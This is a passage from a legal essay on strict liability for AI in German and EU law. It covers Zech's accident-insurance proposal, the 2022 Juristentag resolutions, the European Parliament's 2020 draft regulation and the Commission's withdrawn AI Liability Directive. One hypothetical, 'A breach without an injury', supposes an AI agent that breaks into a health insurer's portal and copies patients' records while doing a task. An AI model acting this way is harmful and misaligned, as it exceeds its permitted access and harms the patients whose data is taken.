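For this situation, Zech considers replacing liability with insurance modelled on Germany's statutory insurance for accidents at work. The victim would only have to show that a type of system on the insurer's list was an essential cause of the harm, without identifying anyone responsible. Manufacturers and professional operators would pay risk-based contributions and in return be exempt from liability. The insurer could charge more for certain kinds of misconduct, recover money from firms that breached their duties, and collect data on accidents. It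 would have the same difficulty tracing the cause, but Zech expects it to be better equipped than an injured person to deal with a technology company. The surgical patient still could not claim, because she cannot show that the robot was involved in her injury at all.

### Manufacturer or operator

An operator can decide how many delivery robots to send out, but it usually cannot change how they recognise a kerb. Zech would therefore make the manufacturer primarily liable. He adds that contracts can pass some of the pressure to improve safety from operators to manufacturers, for example if operators who pay for accidents insist on safer robots.

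The Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“ draws the opposite conclusion from the same division of control. It argues that any strict liability should fall on the operator, who decides where to use the system and benefits for as long as it runs, whereas the manufacturer earns money once, from the sale. The group also says that no German statute makes manufacturers liable without a defect, even for aircraft or medicines. Medicines are a borderline case, because section 84 of the Medicinal Products Act covers unknown dangers, but only where the harmful effects go beyond what medical science considers acceptable, a condition that works much like a defect requirement.

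The group's argument fits a machine that the manufacturer no longer influences after sale, but it fits less well where a company keeps updating the system or runs it on its own servers. For those cases, the group would extend defect-based product liability for as long as the manufacturer has influence, as the German government's 2026 bill does. The group would still not hold the manufacturer liable for harm from systems without a defect, because the user decides what to do with them.

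### When the machine is safer than a person

Gefährdungshaftung is meant for special dangers, but many AI systems may reduce danger. Buiten and Pullen (2022) object in *Towards a Liability Framework for AI in Europe* that AI is often safer and need not carry the inherent risk that usually justifies strict liability. The Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“ likewise notes that an autonomous system may make fewer or less serious mistakes than a person doing the same job.

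Strict liability can still be justified for an AI system that is safer than the alternative. Modern cars are far safer than those of 1909, and their keepers are still strictly liable. The justification depends on how likely and how serious the harm is. If a system is safer, whoever is liable for it pays less in damages.

The comparison matters more where people doing the same task face a milder liability rule. Suppose a task causes expected harm of 150 when careful people do it and 70 when a robot does it, and the two cost the same to employ. If people are liable only for fault and the robot's operator is strictly liable, the firm pays nothing for harm caused by the people and 70 for harm caused by the robot. It will choose the people, and victims will suffer an extra 80 in harm. Road traffic largely avoids this problem because the keeper is strictly liable whether a person or software drives.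 In hospitals, imposing strict liability only on autonomous surgery could lead to surgeons being used even where the robot is better.

### A breach without an injury

Suppose an AI agent, working on a task for the company that built it, breaks into the data portal of a German health insurer and copies patients' records. The insurer has to close the portal, investigate and write to everyone affected.

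The company both builds and runs the system, so it is the kind of defendant Zech has in mind. But a claim under his proposal would fail because the agent was not controlling hardware that hurt anyone, and because unauthorised access to data is neither bodily injury nor property damage. The cost of investigating the breach and warning the people affected is a purely financial loss, which § 7 StVG does not cover either. Those people would have to seek compensation under the separate rules of data protection law.

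Parliament could write a strict liability statute for data breaches, but it could not simply copy the one for cars. It would have to decide which losses count when nobody is injured and no property is damaged, and how to value them.

### Rival proposals

Like Zech, Gerhard Wagner favours stricter liability for manufacturers, but in his 2020 article *Verantwortlichkeit im Zeichen digitaler Technologien* he favours no new strict liability for operators. He also gives autonomy less weight than Zech does. According to the Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“, he holds that whether a system is a special hazard depends only on the probability and severity of harm, not on whether it makes its own decisions.

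Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner think a single rule cannot deal with such different situations, and propose three regimes. If a software agent makes a wrong decision by itself, its user would be liable much as an employer is for an employee. If people and software work together so closely that nobody can separate their contributions, the organisations behind them would share the liability. If interconnected systems cause harm that nobody can trace, a fund similar to Zech's accident insurance would pay. The first regime could in principle cover non-physical harm, such as a data breach, but the victim would have to show that the software's decision was wrong, which the visitor with the broken wrist might find difficult.

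The Austrian Juristentag favoured a general clause, which would let courts apply strict liability to any sufficiently dangerous activity without waiting for a statute. With one, Germany would not have needed seven years to deal with e-scooters. The Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“ rejects such a clause for Germany because firms should be able to know beforehand whether they are strictly liable.

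### What the Juristentag decided in 2022

In Bonn the congress backed strict liability, and in some respects went further than Zech. The Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“ and a report in the legal weekly Betriebs-Berater (2022) list these main resolutions:

- If a digital autonomous system has caused damage, courts should presume that it was defective. Once the defect is established, they should presume that it caused the injury. The manufacturer can rebut both presumptions.
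- The EU should make clear that product liability covers software, and should extend it to development risks in digital products.
- Manufacturers of digital autonomous systems should be strictly liable even without a defect.
- Operators of all digital systems should be liable for presumed fault, unless they can show that they were not to blame.
- Operators should be strictly liable, on the model of § 7 StVG, if their systems endanger people and property to a degree similar to motor vehicles and aircraft.

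Both kinds of strict liability would be set out in separate rules for particular sectors, graded by autonomy and risk. Betriebs-Berater reported that Wagner, who chaired the civil law section, called the results "astonishingly progressive" by the standards of the Juristentag. They also went against his own view on operators. Zech wanted to exempt consumers, but the congress voted to include every operator, private or commercial. It published no reasons, so it is hard to tell which of Zech's arguments persuaded the members.

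The Juristentag's resolutions do not bind the German parliament, and they leave open which systems are as dangerous as cars. In March 2023 the Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“ said it could see none that needed a new rule. It pointed out that self-driving cars and autonomous drones already fall under strict liability, and that patients can decide about autonomous medical devices after a doctor has explained the risks. The group did not list pavement robots, although a cyclist who falls because of one has not agreed to the risk as a patient has. But a small robot at walking pace is hardly as dangerous as a car, so the cyclist's claim might fail the Juristentag's test as well. The German parliament would have to settle cases like this one by one before it could write a statute, as the European Parliament had already found when it tried to draw up a list of high-risk systems in 2020.

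## Why the European Union did not adopt strict liability for AI

The EU came closest to strict liability for AI in October 2020, when the European Parliament voted for a draft regulation that would have made the operator of a high-risk AI system strictly liable, much like the keeper of a car. But only the European Commission can formally propose a law of this kind. In 2022 it proposed a directive without strict liability, and it withdrew that proposal in 2025.

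### The Expert Group of 2019

The idea came from the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, an independent group of lawyers that the Commission had set up. Its 2019 report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies*, recommended strict liability for technologies that operate in public spaces and can typically cause significant harm, such as vehicles and drones. Smart home appliances would not normally qualify.

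The operator, meaning whoever controls the risk and benefits from the technology, would be liable. Many digital systems have more than one operator. A supermarket that sends out delivery robots is the frontend operator because it decides when and where they drive. The company that keeps updating their software and supplies their maps is the backend operator. The group wanted to hold liable whichever of the two had more control over the risk, which could be hard for an injured pedestrian to find out.

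The group supported compulsory insurance where the possible harm was frequent or severe. It also thought lawmakers might have to rethink the usual defences, which they had written with human control in mind. It left open the amounts and the exact list of technologies.

### Parliament's draft regulation

*Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, a European Parliament resolution of 20 October 2020, contains a complete draft law of fifteen articles. Axel Voss, a German conservative, prepared the resolution in the legal affairs committee, and Parliament passed it by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions.

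Under Article 4, the operator of a high-risk AI system is strictly liable for harm the system causes. The operator cannot avoid liability by arguing that it was careful or that the system acted autonomously. Only force majeure excludes liability. Both kinds of operator are liable, and under Article 11 the victim can demand full compensation from either without having to show which had more control. The operators settle that between themselves afterwards.

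As an exception, a backend operator that also counts as the producer is liable only under product liability law if somebody else is the frontend operator, so the victim has to prove a defect. In the supermarket example, the robot company would probably benefit from this exception, although it is the one that can improve the robots and Zech would have made it primarily liable.

Like § 7 StVG, the draft covers death, injury and property damage. It also covers "significant immaterial harm" if it leads to a verifiable economic loss. The second rule might have helped patients whose health records an AI agent had copied, if the agent was listed as high-risk and the patients could show such a loss.

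Article 7 sets generous time limits. Claims for death or injury expire 30 years after the harm. Claims for property damage and economic loss expire 10 years after the damage or 30 years after the operation that caused it, whichever comes first.

For AI systems that are not on the list, Article 8 keeps fault-based liability but presumes that the operator was at fault. For example, if an unlisted sweeping machine knocks down a pedestrian, the cleaning company can rebut the presumption by showing that it chose a suitable machine, put it into service properly, monitored it and regularly installed all available updates. The pedestrian then gets nothing from the company, even if nobody can explain the machine's behaviour. If a hacker caused the accident but cannot be traced or has no money, the company still has to pay.

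### How the draft compares with car liability

Parliament justified the operator's liability by comparing the operator's control over the risk to a car owner's. The table compares the main rules, along with those the Commission proposed two years later.

| | § 7 StVG | Parliament's draft, listed systems | Commission's proposal of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The keeper | The frontend and backend operators | Whoever was at fault |
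| For what | Motor vehicles | High-risk AI systems | AI systems in general |
| For which harm | Death, injury, property damage | The same, plus some immaterial harm | Whatever national law covers |
| Main defence | Force majeure | Force majeure | No fault, or no causal link |
| Cap for death and injury | €5 million, or €10 million for automated driving | €2 million | None |
| Compulsory insurance | Yes | Yes | No |

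The cap is the biggest difference from German law. If a pedestrian needs care costing €3 million, the keeper of a driverless car in Germany owes all of it. The operator of a listed sweeping machine would owe €2 million, and the pedestrian would need another legal basis for the rest. For property damage and immaterial harm, the cap is €1 million. Article 6 lists treatment costs and lost earnings but not pain and suffering, for which a German keeper must pay.

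In his draft report of May 2020, Voss (2020) had proposed caps of €10 million and €2 million, the same figures as in German law for automated driving. Each cap limited the total compensation for everyone hurt in one incident. The adopted text applies the lower cap of €2 million to "an affected person" but keeps the draft's rule that compensation must be reduced if several victims' combined claims exceed the maximum. If the sweeping machine injures two people who each lose €1.5 million, both would seem to receive full compensation under the first provision, but only €1 million each under the second.

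The draft regulation was also meant to prevail over national law if the two classified an AI system differently for strict liability. If the Commission had put driverless cars on the list, a court might have had to decide whether German victims could still rely on the higher German caps. The EU rule could therefore have weakened victims' protection for the AI systems that German law already covered best.

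### A list with nothing on it

All of the draft's strict liability rules depend on the annex, which was supposed to list all high-risk systems and the sectors where people use them. In the adopted text, the annex contains only a heading and an ellipsis in brackets.

The annex to Voss's draft had five entries: drones, vehicles at automation levels 4 and 5, autonomous traffic management systems, autonomous robots, and autonomous cleaning devices for public places. *Regulating high-risk AI*, by the law firm CMS, also mentions them. "Autonomous robots" is so broad that it might include a toy. Voss noted that the annex should eventually be as detailed as EU vehicle regulations. Parliament left that work to the Commission, which was to review the list at least every six months with help from an expert committee.

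Parliament adopted a general definition under which a system is high-risk if its autonomous operation has a significant potential to cause harm "in a manner that is random and goes beyond what can reasonably be expected". How significant the potential is depends on the severity and likelihood of the harm, the system's autonomy and the way people use it. According to the recitals, which explain the draft, the people at risk are mostly strangers, such as passers-by in a public square, whereas in surgery the patient has usually agreed.

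The reference to randomness in Parliament's definition fits badly with Gefährdungshaftung, which makes the keeper of a car liable for the expected danger that it will run someone over. A heavy cleaning robot that regularly injures people in a well-understood way could arguably fall outside the definition, while a less dangerous robot that fails in unexpected ways would fall within it. Wagner's test avoids this problem because it depends only on the probability and severity of harm.

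Paragraph 21 of the resolution would have made the boundary even less certain. If a system that the Commission had not yet assessed caused repeated incidents with serious harm, its operator would still be strictly liable, and a later listing would apply retroactively from the first proven incident. This would have protected the early victims of a new technology, but operators could not have known beforehand whether they needed insurance. Parliament did not include this rule in the articles of its draft.

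### What the Commission proposed instead

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive*, proposed on 28 September 2022, would have left national fault-based liability in place and made claims easier to prove. The Commission published it together with the proposal that became the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853).

Under Article 3, someone who suspects that a high-risk AI system injured them can ask the provider or user for the relevant records. If the provider or user refuses, the victim can ask a court to order disclosure, even before suing anyone for damages. The conditions resemble those in the new product liability rules. But if a defendant disobeys the order, the court presumes the breach of the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove, whereas under the product liability rules it presumes a defect.

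Article 4 contains a rebuttable presumption of causation. It covers one link in the chain, between the defendant's fault and what the AI system did or failed to do. The victim has to establish three things first:

- The defendant broke a duty of care that was directly intended to prevent this kind of damage. The presumption from Article 3 can count as proof of this.
- It is reasonably likely that the breach influenced the system's output.
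- The output caused the damage.

Suppose the firm in the earlier example had let the warehouse robot work outside its approved area, and the robot broke the visitor's wrist there. The visitor proves this breach and shows that the robot's arm hit her. She doesn't have to explain how the wrong location led to the sudden swing, because the court presumes that it did. The firm can still try to prove that the robot's arm would have swung the same way anywhere.

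If the firm and the manufacturer had followed every rule, the injured person would have no claim under the directive, because there would be no breach on which the court could base a presumption. The directive would have helped injured people deal with the opacity of AI systems, but not with accidents that happen despite proper care.

For high-risk systems, the presumption would not apply if the victim could reasonably get the evidence and expertise to prove the causal link. For other systems, it would apply only if the link was excessively difficult to prove. The directive would not have covered cases where AI merely advised a person who then made the decision. Zech draws a similar line between an infusion pump and a program that advises a doctor.

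### Why the Commission left strict liability out

The explanatory memorandum to the proposal gives two reasons. National legal traditions differ, and products that could endanger the general public and justify strict liability were "not yet widely available on the market". The Commission therefore proposed to collect data on incidents and reconsider strict liability and compulsory insurance later. It suggested holding this review five years after the deadline for national legislation, which would have been seven years after the directive's entry into force.

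The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) compared three options: easing the burden of proof, easing it and adding strict liability for certain systems, and easing it with a later review. Under the second option, strict liability would have applied only to professional operators, as Zech had suggested. The Commission's staff thought autonomous drones and vehicles might qualify, but not stationary robots in closed areas that endanger only a few people.

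They scored each option on six criteria, on a scale from −5 to +5. Options 1 and 3 got 4 points on each, for a total of 24. Option 2 got 21, because it lost a point each on legal certainty, coherence and proportionality. The staff gave these reasons:

- It was still difficult to define the right systems precisely, and a firm needs to know whether it must buy insurance.
- The operator of an AI system could be strictly liable while somebody doing the same job with other technology was not.
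- Easier proof might be enough, in which case strict liability would interfere with national law for no good reason.

Cost did not decide the outcome. Option 2 scored the same as the others on efficiency. The staff estimated that strict liability with compulsory insurance would raise annual liability premiums in the EU by €12 million to €38 million, compared with €5 million to €16 million for easier proof alone. Even the highest estimate is less than 0.1 percent of total liability premiums, which were more than €42 billion a year. The estimates are rough because there were hardly any accidents to base them on, but they don't support the fear that a narrow rule would have been ruinously expensive.

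The scores also don't reflect an advantage of strict liability. All three options received 4 points for compensating victims, although according to the text, strict liability could do this even more effectively. A one-point advantage there would have reduced the gap from three points to two.

The staff also named the opposition of business and "political feasibility" among their reasons for choosing option 3. In the public consultation, 59 of 84 business respondents opposed minimum EU rules on strict liability, which would have let member states go further, and 35 opposed fully uniform rules. But 68 of 88 citizens supported uniform rules, and almost all of the nine small and medium-sized firms that answered individually favoured strict liability.

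The argument that it was too early is only partly convincing. Prussia made railways strictly liable within weeks of opening its first line, so a legislature need not wait for accident statistics. But Prussian lawmakers knew which technology they were regulating. In 2022 the obvious candidates for an EU list were driverless cars, and almost all member states already had strict liability for cars. An EU rule would have added most for products such as delivery robots and cleaning machines, which were harder to define and less dangerous. The Commission's caution is therefore easier to defend than its reference to the market alone would suggest.

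### The withdrawal

The directive made little progress. Parliament suspended work on it until the EU had adopted the AI Act, its general law on AI systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, which tracks the proposal, the Commission sent an updated text in July 2024. In September, a study by Parliament's research service recommended broadening the proposal into a regulation on liability for software and discussed combining fault-based and strict liability.

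On 11 February 2025, the Commission announced in its work programme that it planned to withdraw the proposal. According to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025), the official reason was that the Commission foresaw no agreement, and it would consider whether to make a new proposal or choose another approach. The Council of the European Union's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025) confirms that the Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July. The Commission published it in the Official Journal on 6 October.

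Lexis+ reported that Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioner responsible for relations with Parliament and the member states, said the Commission had looked for proposals that were stuck, some for years. That description fits the AI liability proposal, but much of its delay came from waiting for the AI Act. The member states had held only preliminary discussions in a working group and Parliament had not voted, so the Commission was largely predicting a deadlock.

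Some observers suspected American pressure. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the announcement followed a Paris summit at which US Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation. It considers American influence possible but adds that the proposal's prospects were already poor.

Parliament was divided over the proposed AI Liability Directive. In May 2025 its internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary, and asked the legal affairs committee to propose rejecting it. This position was reasonable, since the new Product Liability Directive already provided for disclosure and presumptions in claims against manufacturers. But the new directive did not help businesses whose property an AI system had damaged or people who wanted to sue a careless operator, both of whom the withdrawn proposal would have covered.

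IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) describes a conflict between the technology lobby and consumer advocates, and reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, argued that the directive would have led to fragmented rules across the EU. Her point has some force, because member states could have kept or introduced stricter rules alongside the directive. But their laws differ at least as much without it, and reducing fragmentation was a main reason the Commission gave for proposing it in 2022. Her argument supports a uniform regulation better than it supports having no EU rule.

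The withdrawn proposal would have required a review of whether to introduce strict liability, but did not itself impose it. Member states can still introduce it themselves, because EU product liability law allows national strict liability based on something other than a defect. The German parliament could therefore adopt a hazard-based rule for operators without waiting for EU legislation.

In 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study by the Italian law professor Andrea Bertolini for Parliament's legal affairs committee, returned to strict liability. It recommended strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with a single operator responsible to the victim, so that victims would not have to work out which firm in a long chain had control. Parliament's account of the file ends with the withdrawal in October 2025 and mentions no new proposal.

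### Why the AI Act's high-risk class is a poor trigger

Any new proposal would again have to specify which systems are high-risk. Lawmakers could use the AI Act's existing high-risk class instead of writing their own list. The Commission did so in 2022 for the disclosure of evidence, where this made sense because the AI Act requires firms to document these systems, so they have records to disclose.

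The high-risk class is much less suitable for strict liability. It includes AI in certain products that need an outside safety assessment, such as medical devices and lifts, and AI for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and examining asylum applications. These uses are included largely because bad decisions can violate people's fundamental rights, and such decisions seldom injure anyone physically.

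If strict liability covered only death, injury and property damage, it would hardly ever apply to uses such as sorting job applications. Employers might still have to buy insurance for accidents that the sorting program cannot cause.

Extending strict liability to financial loss creates a different problem. Suppose an employer uses AI to choose one of 200 applicants. The system contributed to the rejection of the other 199, but the employer shouldn't have to compensate them all. A court would have to determine who was rejected wrongly, for example because of their sex or because the system misread their qualifications. That means judging whether the decision was right, which is the kind of inquiry strict liability is meant to avoid. A court doesn't need to make that judgment after a car accident, because a broken leg is a harm whether or not anyone drove badly.

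The withdrawn directive would have suited the applicants better. If a provider had trained the system on data that did not meet the AI Act's quality requirements, a court could have presumed that this influenced the rejection. Compensation would still have depended on national law, including the rules against discrimination.

The high-risk class can also exclude physically dangerous systems. Whether a delivery robot belongs to it depends largely on what the robot's AI does and whether product safety law requires an outside body to assess it. But a cyclist who might fall over the robot faces the same danger whether or not the robot is classified as high-risk. Conversely, a stationary industrial robot can be high-risk under the AI Act even if it works behind a fence, a setting in which the Commission's staff thought strict liability inappropriate.

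Parliament's 2020 definition of high-risk AI was closer to the purpose of hazard liability because it was based on the danger to strangers in public places. Lawmakers who wanted to use it would still have to write the list of high-risk systems, which Parliament left blank.
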